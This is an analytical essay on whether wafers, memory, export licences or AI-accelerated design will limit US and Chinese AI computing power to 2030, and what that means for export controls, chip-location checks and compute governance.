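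So the episode is weak evidence of how much a long ban would slow Chinese designers. Installed software usually keeps working until its licence key expires. BIS had clarified its controls on some of these keys in December 2024, which would let it block renewals of controlled programs as well as new sales. A long ban would probably hurt most at the finest processes, where designers need close cooperation between the EDA company and the foundry. At older processes, designers could use Chinese tools, such as Empyrean's, or pirated copies.

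A ban would also be expensive for the United States. China accounted for about 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue in 2024, and if American companies lost that market for good, Chinese EDA companies would gain the customers they have so far struggled to win. Washington traded the restriction away quickly, which suggests that it valued other things more.

### Who may use an advanced foundry

Chip designers cannot copy TSMC's manufacturing capability the way they can copy software. BIS notes that only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so it is easier to supervise them than their many customers.

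BIS first tried to stop companies from redesigning chips to get round the rules by restricting specific customers. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to its list of restricted companies. Foundries everywhere now need a licence to send them advanced chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. One of the designers, Biren, had reportedly slowed the links of its own AI chip a year earlier to stay under the 2022 limits. That redesign preserved its access to TSMC for a year, until the listing.

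Listing a chip designer doesn't stop it from ordering through another company, as Huawei did through Sophgo. The foundry often cannot tell what it is making, because its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and the file alone may not reveal the chip's performance. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But a customer could order a die just below that threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful chip.

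The foundry rule of January 2025 therefore starts from two facts that the foundry knows for itself, the manufacturing process and the type of transistor. If a logic chip uses a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer, or transistors that are not flat, the foundry must treat it as a controlled data-centre chip. In the original rule there were three ways to overcome this presumption:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as authorised.
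- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The count is the area of the dies multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre, so leaving parts of a die empty does not lower it. If the process fits 100 million per square millimetre, a chip reaches the 30 billion limit at 300 square millimetres.

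Better design weakens this limit over time. The H100 has 80 billion transistors by Nvidia's count and a TPP of about 15,800. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900. At the B300's ratio (208 billion transistors and a TPP of 56,000), it would have a TPP of about 8,100. Both figures are above 4,800, the level at which a chip is controlled. The official counting method usually gives a higher number of transistors than Nvidia's, which would bring both figures closer to 4,800. Such a chip would still legally need a licence, but the foundry would no longer have to presume so, and a dishonest customer could exploit that.

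To be approved, a designer sends BIS details of its ownership, record-keeping and plans, and a committee of several US agencies examines the designer's history of compliance and ability to prevent diversion. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China cannot apply. The first list had 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Tesla and OpenAI's partner Broadcom, but not OpenAI itself.

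Authorised status was meant as a temporary arrangement for other designers in friendly countries. It is open to those with headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, as long as they have no parent company in China. They must fill in a questionnaire for the foundry, which reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry must also investigate warning signs, such as a customer that pays too much or names a freight company as the final recipient.

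This status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the date to 31 December 2026 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). After that, a designer must have applied for full approval to be authorised, and the authorisation lasts only 180 days. A new chip can take up to 26 weeks (182 days) to go through the factory once. If a start-up applies on the day it sends its design to the foundry and BIS takes longer than half a year to decide, its status could run out before it receives its first chips. The start-up could lose more time waiting for BIS than it saved by using AI in design.

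### What changed in November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November closed the second and third ways to designers in certain countries, as National Law Review explains. These are China, several other groups of restricted countries, and the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to which the rule extends chip licensing. The two ways are also closed to a designer whose ultimate parent is in any of these countries. A Chinese designer cannot be approved or authorised, so it now generally needs a licence. It seems to need one even for a phone chip with 15 billion transistors, if TSMC makes the chip with an advanced process.

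The rule also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, even if the chips are going to a friendly country. Israel is not the rule's target, but it has a large chip-design industry, and Holland & Knight points out that its companies cannot become authorised. Any that BIS has not yet approved face immediate disruption.

BIS says the change is needed to oversee companies that want to use advanced factories in third countries. According to the National Law Review article, the rule closes three routes to computing power: having Chinese designs made at foreign foundries, renting chips, and obtaining diverted chips. The foundry route depends most on design, so faster design would have helped Chinese companies most there. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still soften the details.

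How strictly foundries apply the rule will matter as much as its wording. TSMC has strong reasons to comply, since it depends on American customers and tools. But a Chinese company could set up a chip design company in an allied country and hide who owns it. The ownership checks make this harder, and the front company would need to deceive the foundry, the packaging company and BIS.

### Licences for the models themselves

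Governments could also restrict the AI models that speed up design. One of two legal tools the United States has had for this, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026.

The other tool is the is-informed letter. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes one that the Commerce Department sent to the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The reported reason, which had nothing to do with chips, was that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so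 it switched the models off for everyone.

Two weeks later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. On 1 July foreign customers regained access to Fable, with stricter safeguards. It is unclear whether foreign users outside the exempted groups still need a licence for Mythos. Removing the AI Diffusion Rule does not settle the question, because the requirement rests on broader export law that remains in force.

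The case showed that Washington can cut off a running model within days, but doing so would be a clumsy way to slow Chinese chip design. OpenAI and Anthropic already exclude customers in China, so a further ban would mainly affect designers who use the models through intermediaries, along with all other foreign users. Chinese designers can also download open-weight models, which Woodward and Rogoyski compare to the encryption software that the United States failed to keep from spreading in the 1990s.

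Open-weight models are not yet as good as the best closed models, at least at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In a joint British and American evaluation in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20. Hacking is a different skill from writing RTL, but both require long chains of precise technical work. Chinese chip designers who rely on open models probably get less help than OpenAI's engineers. That gap could close quickly, and requiring a licence for the American models would not prevent that.

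### A fast designer without a foundry

One option for a company that can design a chip in three months but cannot use TSMC is a process coarser than 16 nanometres with flat transistors, which the foundry rule's presumption does not cover. Nvidia's 28-nanometre K20X, from 2012, had about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, while the H100 has about 98 million. At the K20X's density, the company would need nearly eight times as much silicon to match the H100's transistor count, and a chip above the TPP limits would still be controlled.

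It can also keep the finished design and hope for a licence. This would save up to the whole design time if the licence came, but until then the design would become dated and add no computing power. American designers who make special chips for China face a similar problem. The January 2026 rule's protection of US orders extends to foundry capacity (Federal Register, 2026), and a new design does not change that.

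A Chinese company's best use of fast design is probably to move a chip from one foundry to another. SMIC, which lies outside these rules, cannot manufacture a layout drawn for TSMC's process because the two foundries' transistors and wiring differ. Engineers have to repeat most of the physical design and much of the testing. If AI cut that work from a year to a few months, a company that lost its foreign foundry would resume production much sooner, but with a weaker chip and in quantities limited by the wafers and HBM stacks it could obtain in China.

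## Which constraint binds, for whom and when?

Even if AI lets a Chinese company redraw its chip for SMIC in three months, the company still has to wait for wafers and memory. Two small calculations compare that wait with the time saved in design. The first adds up the months before a new chip is useful, and the second counts the chips a laboratory can get in a year. Both combine published figures with assumptions, some of them weak.

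### From first idea to volume production

delay = design + tape-out to first use + first use to volume production

The calculation uses an ordinary design time of 30 months, the midpoint of HotHardware's two to three years. The later stages follow Jalapeño's schedule, which has 13 months from tape-out to the planned first deployment and about 24 months from tape-out to volume production.

| Design time | Months to first use | Months to volume production |
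|---|---|---|
| 30 months (ordinary) | 43 | 54 |
| 16 months (Jalapeño, counted from the first hiring) | 29 | 40 |
| 9 months (Jalapeño, OpenAI's count) | 22 | 33 |
| 1 week (hypothetical) | 13 | 24 |

Cutting design from 30 months to nine shortens the wait for volume production by 39 percent. Cutting it again, from nine months to one week, makes design 39 times as fast but shortens the remaining wait by only 27 percent.

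The weakest assumption is the 24 months after tape-out, because Jalapeño is a new team's first chip and its deployment dates are still plans. An experienced company might reach volume production a year after tape-out. Faster design would then matter more, because one-week design would cut the total from 21 months to 12.

The wait is probably longer at SMIC. JP Morgan's estimate of SMIC's production time implies that two trips through the factory add ten months, so a chip designed in a week would still need 34 months. Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output assumes only five months from wafer to finished chip, which would reduce the total to 28 months. Licensing can also delay imported chips. Nvidia's H200 licences took more than half a year, although an exporter can apply while the factory is still making the chips.

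### What an earlier chip is worth

A chip can use only the ideas its designers had when they started. Suppose new ideas improve chips by a factor of *g* each year. A team that shortens its design time then gains:

gain in performance = *g*^(years saved)

Going from 30 months to nine saves 1.75 years. Assuming *g* is 1.4, the gain is 1.4^1.75, or about 1.8 times.

The gain from faster design happens only once. If the slow team's chips score 100 in 2027, they will score 140 in 2028 and 196 in 2029. The fast team's will score 180, 252 and 353. The fast team's score stays 1.8 times as high because both teams improve by 40 percent a year. Cutting design time to one week would raise the ratio to 2.3, and no more saving is possible after that.

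The formula assumes that progress depends on how much time passes. If it depended on the number of chip generations instead, shorter design cycles would raise *g*. But much of the recent progress in Nvidia's GPUs came with new manufacturing processes, and a designer cannot get a new TSMC process sooner by finishing more designs.

The value of *g* also depends on what is scarce. The next table applies the same 1.75-year saving to several measures. It uses the GPU trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues compiled, along with the comparison between Nvidia's H100 and B300.

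| Measure | Yearly factor *g* | Gain from 1.75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used here | 1.40 | 1.8 |
| 16-bit arithmetic per GPU | 1.62 | 2.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic per gigabyte of memory | 1.32 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit arithmetic per die, H100 to B300 | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.99 | 1.0 |

A lab that is short of memory and mainly generates text for users might therefore gain almost nothing from getting its next chip 21 months early, while one that trains models with plenty of memory could gain a factor of two.

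AI could have a more lasting effect by raising *g*. The best evidence is OpenAI's work on AMD's next GPU. OpenAI says AMD has already included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. OpenAI's best result was a 14 percent gain. If a year of ordinary circuit work yields that much, and AI can do the same work in five months, the yearly gain from circuits would rise to 37 percent. With all other progress unchanged, *g* would rise from 1.4 to about 1.7. After three years, the faster growth would have added as much as the whole one-off gain, and the benefit would keep growing.

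That is an optimistic reading of one company's claim. The models improved circuits within an existing architecture, and the easiest improvements may come first. But OpenAI reports similar earlier results. It says it started using its o3-mini model on Jalapeño in early 2025, and that its models' changes cut the vector unit's area by about 13 percent and worked in the finished chip. Repeated gains of this size on AMD's next two or three generations would be strong evidence that *g* has risen.

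### Two laboratories in 2026

The second calculation uses the supply formula from the start, with licences as one of the limits:

yearly computing power = performance per chip × min(chips the wafers allow, chips the memory allows, chips the licences allow)

It measures performance in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. One laboratory is American and buys from Nvidia, and the other is Chinese and buys from Huawei. It assumes each gets a tenth of its supplier's 2026 output, as estimated by Epoch AI.

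| | US laboratory | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the wafers allow | 650,000 (assumption) | 600,000 |
| Chips the memory allows | 590,000 | 150,000 |
| Chips the licences allow | No limit | No limit on Huawei's chips |
| Performance per chip | 3.9 H100s | 0.59 H100s |
| Yearly computing power | 2.3 million H100s | 88,000 H100s |

Memory is the binding constraint for both laboratories, but this result is much more certain for the Chinese one. Its wafer figure assumes that Huawei gets 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, the most that SemiAnalysis needed in its baseline scenario, and about 25 chips from each. Huawei could lose three quarters of those wafers, or SMIC's yield could fall from 35 to about 9 percent, before wafers became the tighter limit.

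For the American laboratory, the wafer figure is a guess, because TSMC does not publish how much capacity each customer gets. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's output from Nvidia's share of the world's HBM, about 52 percent in 2026, and so already assumed that memory is the limit. If wafers allowed 10 percent fewer chips than memory does, the laboratory would lose only a tenth of its computing power. But a better design would become much more valuable, because a chip like Jalapeño saves wafers, which would then be the limit, and hardly any HBM.

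The following table changes one assumption at a time for the Chinese laboratory. It counts each imported chip as one H100, which slightly understates the computing power of AMD's MI325X.

| Change | H100 equivalents | Lead of the US laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88,000 | 26 times |
| Twice the wafers | 88,000 | 26 times |
| Only memory made in China | 50,000 | 46 times |
| 10,000 H200s, about what large companies reportedly received | 98,000 | 23 times |
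| Design saves 1.75 years, with *g* at 1.4 | 159,000 | 15 times |
| Twice the memory | 176,000 | 13 times |
| 150,000 imported chips, the most BIS approved for one buyer | 238,000 | 10 times |
| Half of Huawei's output instead of a tenth | 440,000 | 5 times |
| 950,000 imported chips, as Alibaba requested | 1.04 million | 2.2 times |

Licences make the largest difference in this table. Filling Alibaba's request, reported in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, would have added more computing power than Huawei will produce for all of China in 2026. However, Nvidia would have needed enough HBM to make the chips, and Beijing would have had to allow them in.

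Faster design also helps the Chinese laboratory, but the useful gain of about 70,000 H100s is less than half of what the approved imports would have added. To match the American laboratory through design alone, Huawei would need a chip 26 times as powerful that used no more memory. Improving by 40 percent a year, Huawei would take almost ten years to get there, even if Nvidia made no progress.

CSIS argues that one well-supplied laboratory matters more than the national total, and the row on concentration supports this. If Beijing gave half of Huawei's chips to a single company, that company would trail the American company by only a factor of five. But every other Chinese customer would get fewer chips, and the American company would still have the better chips for training.

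The table's row on Chinese memory depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's HBM production as the capacity reached by the end of each year, and allows five months for wafers to become chips. These two assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If they are wrong, Huawei will have many of those chips earlier than the table implies.

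Renting would add to all of these totals. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated in May that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI computing power. An increase of 60 percent would give the Chinese laboratory in the first row of the table about 141,000 H100s. But since November, large rentals of this kind have generally needed a licence.

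### Forecasts for the two countries

National forecasts also show a large American lead, though they measure different things. The next table compares Huawei's yearly output with Nvidia's. Its first row gives McGuire's high case, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

| Forecast | Year | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| High case (CFR) | 2025 | 5% |
| High case (CFR) | 2026 | 4% |
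| High case (CFR) | 2027 | 2% |
| All sources of memory (Epoch AI) | 2026 | Under 4%, at most 6% |
| Chinese HBM only (Epoch AI) | 2028 | About 1% |
| Chinese HBM only, measured by memory bandwidth (Epoch AI) | 2028 | 3.2% |
| Smuggled HBM equal to ten times the Chinese supply (Epoch AI) | 2028 | 11% |
| Very fast growth in Chinese memory (Epoch AI) | 2030 | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI considers the smuggling case implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Huawei's chips are less far behind in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, so the gap for generating text is smaller than the usual comparison suggests, though it is still about 30 to 1.

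These forecasts cover only new chips from one company in each country. China's existing stock is larger because Chinese companies bought many American chips before the rules tightened. CSIS expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of only about three to one. In its estimate, more than half of China's accelerators were chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and CSIS counted each as one accelerator.

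A later estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's stock at about 2.8 million H100s. Two analysts reached that number independently, one from the supply of chips and one from the demand for computing. Their agreement is encouraging, but the demand estimate depends heavily on how busy Chinese chips are. In the demand-side article for ChinaTalk, the analyst finds that known uses require at least 558,000 H100s and multiplies this by five, assuming the whole fleet is 20 percent busy. At 40 percent, the estimate would be 1.4 million. In the supply-side article, the other analyst claims accuracy only within a factor of ten.

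Sales forecasts can give a misleading impression of the balance of computing power. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese companies supplying 86 percent, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. That would make China largely independent of foreign suppliers, but the Chinese companies' sales of about $58 billion would be roughly half of what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in the quarter to October 2026. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 also buys 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic as one spent on Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

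### Could AI-driven design matter far more later?

The calculations so far assume AI only speeds up an otherwise ordinary industry. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, considers what happens if AI takes over the research completely. Better AI could then produce better chips, which would run more and better AI researchers, who would improve the chips again. The paper describes three such feedback loops.

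| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone speeds up over time | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to make the new chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
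| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

The last column measures effective compute, which counts more efficient software as if it were extra computing power. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough, and their own summary gives 10¹³ for software. They think chip technology is likely to improve only a hundredfold with the current kind of hardware, but even that would take almost 14 years at 40 percent a year.

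Whether a loop speeds up depends on the return to research. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the effort makes chips four times as good. The same number of chips can then run four times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of effort comes sooner. If doubling the effort made chips only 1.4 times as good, each round would take longer and progress would slow. Historically, each doubling of spending and other inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in operations per dollar. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the chip loop would probably speed up.

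If they are right, *g* would rise from 1.4 to 1.7 and keep rising, and a company or country with the best AI designers might eventually overcome a shortage of factories. This is the most serious argument against treating design as a one-off gain. But the argument also applies beyond design, because the chip-technology loop includes the research behind TSMC's processes and ASML's machines.

One argument against a fast chip loop is that chip research needs more than thinking. The historical return of five doublings came from equipment, test wafers and experiments as well as researchers. Davidson and colleagues expect the return to thinking alone to be lower, but still above one. In a simple model where each input has a fixed share of the effect, the return stays above one if thinking's share is more than a fifth. That seems likely for chip architecture but is less clear for new manufacturing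 processes, where the engineers in Lam Research's study had to pay for every test of a recipe. If researchers cannot do without test wafers, a hundred times as many AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same few results.

Time is a stronger objection, at least until 2030. For the loop to complete one turn, companies have to make new chips in large numbers and use them to design the next ones. If design takes nine months, a turn takes 33 months on Jalapeño's schedule, so only one full turn fits between late 2026 and the end of 2030. Cutting design to one week would make room for two. But Davidson and colleagues expect factories to start making a new design within weeks, and estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months. On that schedule, four turns would fit.

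They also respond to the general point about delays, arguing that AI will take over the quickest kinds of research first and that the resulting progress will help shorten the slower ones, for example by finding faster ways to build factories. They add that the slowest parts, such as basic materials science, contribute only a small share of progress. This is plausible in the long run. But even a factory built by faster methods has to be finished before it can make chips, and the memory makers' experience in 2026 shows how long a shortage can last after everyone has noticed it.

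The software loop is a better response because it needs no factory. Laboratories have time to train about 16 successive generations of models between late 2026 and the end of 2030. More efficient software would raise the output of every chip a laboratory already has. It would not by itself close the gap between laboratories, since the one with more chips can run more experiments and use the improvements more widely. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect an explosion based on software alone to happen first in the United States. An explosion that also depended on building factories would be more likely to involve China, which can expand its industry quickly.

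On this evidence, physical bottlenecks will probably limit what AI-driven chip design can do before 2030. Forethought's argument becomes much stronger in the 2030s, because there would be time to complete several turns of the chip loop and build new factories.

A rough calculation with a higher *g* supports the same view. Suppose AI had raised *g* from 1.4 to 1.7 at the start of 2027. With nine-month design, the chips in volume production at the end of 2030 would contain ideas from about April 2028 and be 1.3 times as good as they would otherwise have been. With one-week design, they would contain ideas from the end of 2028 and be 1.5 times as good. Even if chips had instead improved threefold each year from 2027, the gain by the end of 2030 would be between 2.6 and 4.6 times. That would be an enormous change for the industry, but it is still much smaller than Nvidia's lead over Huawei, and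 Nvidia's designers would also be using AI.

### Scenarios to 2030

| Scenario | Binding constraint for a US laboratory | Binding constraint for a Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Shortages last as long as manufacturers expect | Wafers or memory in 2027, mostly memory until 2030 | HBM until about 2028, then also the performance of Huawei's chips |
| Data centres run short of power | Electricity from about 2028 | As above |
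| Washington and Beijing both allow imports in 2027 | As in the first scenario, with more competition for HBM | Number of licences, or the chips Nvidia will supply |
| AI greatly speeds up chip research in 2027 | Memory and wafers until new designs reach volume around 2029 | HBM and SMIC's process, with better designs arriving around 2030 |

The first scenario is the most likely, because it requires no political change and the manufacturers' investment plans already point to it. SK Hynix's prediction of a memory shortage through 2030 could be wrong if AI companies cut their orders. American laboratories would then have enough chips, but Chinese ones would still be short.

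The essay *The Mirror Scarcity* (University of Washington, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of a 47-gigawatt power shortfall in the United States by 2028. If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 drew 1,400 watts, as a GB300 does, they would use about 8 gigawatts in total, before cooling and other equipment. Two or three more years of such growth could make electricity the tightest limit again. A chip that does more work per watt, as Jalapeño does, would then be worth more to an American company than one that saves wafers. China is less likely to have this problem because it has about two and a half times the generating capacity of the United States.

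Renewed imports would be the fastest way for China to gain computing power. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist, they could enter mainland China within weeks of a political decision and would add about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output. Newly made chips would take more than half a year to arrive. No redesign of Huawei's chips could have a comparable effect in 2027.

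Chip designers can also change which constraint binds by using less memory. Early reports gave Nvidia's Rubin Ultra a terabyte of memory per chip, but Epoch AI cites newer reports that the company is considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. The same amount of HBM would then supply about five times as many chips, and wafers would probably become Nvidia's tightest limit. Huawei could do the same, but it would need more logic dies from SMIC and would soon use up the spare wafer capacity. Using phone-type memory, as in the Ascend 950PR, would have a similar effect. Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include more chips of this kind, though a lasting HBM shortage could change that.

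## What does the answer mean for governing AI through compute?

Memory supply will probably limit AI laboratories in both the United States and China for the next few years, and licences determine how many foreign chips a Chinese laboratory can add. These limits matter for compute governance, in which governments control or monitor AI chips and data centres to steer AI development, because restricting something plentiful achieves little. For example, cutting Huawei off from design software would barely reduce its output in 2026, because it is short of memory.

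| What limits computing power | Matching policy | How soon it acts | How easily governments can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Controls on chipmaking tools and HBM | Often years | They can lift the control at once, but new factories still take years |
| Licensing | Limits on exporting chips and renting them out | Days to stop sales, months to restart them | Easily, except that exported chips rarely come back |
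| Design | Controls on EDA software, AI models and designers | Days for online services | Easily, but no control can recall files that someone has copied |

### If factories are the limit

A ban on selling lithography machines has little effect on chip supply at first. Based on TSMC's figures for building a factory, refusing a machine in late 2026 would reduce chip output from about 2029. Memory controls can also take time to work because buyers can stockpile, as China did with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

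The effects also outlast the policy. If Washington allowed the sales again in 2028, Chinese chipmakers would still have to install the machines, tune their processes and raise their yields.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on deep-ultraviolet lithography and advanced etching tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The restrictions would apply to whole companies and their affiliates, so that SMIC or CXMT could not buy a tool for an old factory and move it to an advanced one. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States extended its own to their products.

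Under the current version of the legislation, companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An earlier version would have barred them from doing so. Refusing permission could act much faster than a ban on new machines, because it would affect factories that are already running.

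Because chip production is concentrated, governments also have few sites to monitor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold, because so few factories and suppliers are involved. Inspectors at those sites could record each chip before it reached its first buyer.

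Chips can be hard to locate once they are sold. Smugglers leave few records, governments that expect a ban may build secret stockpiles, and armies may refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, so a search would find most of it. But if 1 percent of 10 million chips were missing, those 100,000 chips could be enough to train a frontier model, which by Barnett's figures may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

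Some chips are already hard to trace. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

### If licences are the limit

Licensing officials can act almost at once. In 2026, for example, BIS closed a possible gap by notifying exporters that chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

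Restarting sales takes longer than stopping them. Seven months passed between President Trump's decision on the H200 and the first sales to China. Wrongly approving a sale is also harder to correct than wrongly refusing one, because officials can grant a refused licence later but cannot recall a chip that has reached its buyer.

Policy that changes this easily is hard to plan around. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a think-tank memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the United States has not yet decided what its controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success.

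Congress could make the policy steadier by writing it into law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill, as introduced, would also give Congress 30 days to block certain licences before the Commerce Department approved them. But Congress changes its mind too, and in 2025 a similar measure was removed from the annual defence bill, partly because of Nvidia's lobbying.

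### If design is the limit

Governments would then have to control software, AI models and what people know. The ban on EDA sales in 2025 and the letter that led Anthropic to switch off its models in 2026 showed that officials can stop a supplier within days, but they have much less control over copies. Barnett notes that the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so one fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

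A finished model can also run on a cluster of a few GPUs, so a team that uses an open-weight model to design chips doesn't need a large data centre that an inspector might notice.

Barnett suggests that governments could track leading AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work, because few people can advance the frontier. This would be harder with chip designers, who are probably far more numerous, and harder still if AI did most of their work. But designers of advanced chips still need a foundry, so US approval of chip designers remains easier to enforce than any control on what they know.

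### Custom chips and ageing rules

Faster and cheaper design would let more companies make their own chips, which would give officials more products to assess. If 30 companies each finished a new AI chip every 30 months, officials would see 12 new chips a year. With 60 companies each finishing one every nine months, they would see 80. This is only an illustration, since many designs would never get manufacturing capacity.

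Rules written around a few products would become outdated fastest. The January 2026 limits closely fit Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X and will matter little once buyers want different kinds of chips. A formula such as TPP applies to any chip, but a specialised design can be more useful than its TPP suggests, as Nvidia's H20 was.

Faster design could also help governments, because some security features have to be designed into the chip. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports tracking chips, accepts that smugglers can fool location software more easily than tamper-proof hardware, which still needs a lot of research.

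Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters, which count a chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If AI halved the development time, the total would fall from between 5.5 and 8 years to between 4.75 and 6. The other four years, spent replacing old chips, depend mostly on factories and buyers. Saving time on a security feature is also risky, because a hardware flaw could be in millions of chips before anyone found it.

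### How to check where a chip is

The simplest kind of location check needs no new hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so:

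greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Guangzhou, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. A smuggler cannot speed up the signal but could try to copy the chip's secret key and answer from a computer in Malaysia, which would be difficult to do for thousands of chips.

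Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years, about the price of 33 H200s. Google reportedly already tracks its own TPUs in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

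Nvidia's version is called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program that reads data from their GPUs and sends it to Nvidia, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. The program works with the H100 generation and newer chips, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on Blackwell and later generations.

Fleet Intelligence was originally optional, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use it. Nvidia also said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). For scale, 100,000 is less than 2 percent of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Nvidia has not set a date for the requirement or explained exactly how it will check locations. A chip's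 location also doesn't show who is using it over the internet.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act is flexible. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be a location signal or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, quotes this text in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Random inspections would avoid this.

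The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing. The launch of Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that location signals were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

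The bill would help officials find a smuggled chip but not switch it off. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that it forbids kill switches, but the passage the group quotes only prevents officials from reading the bill as requiring them. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a valid licence to operate.

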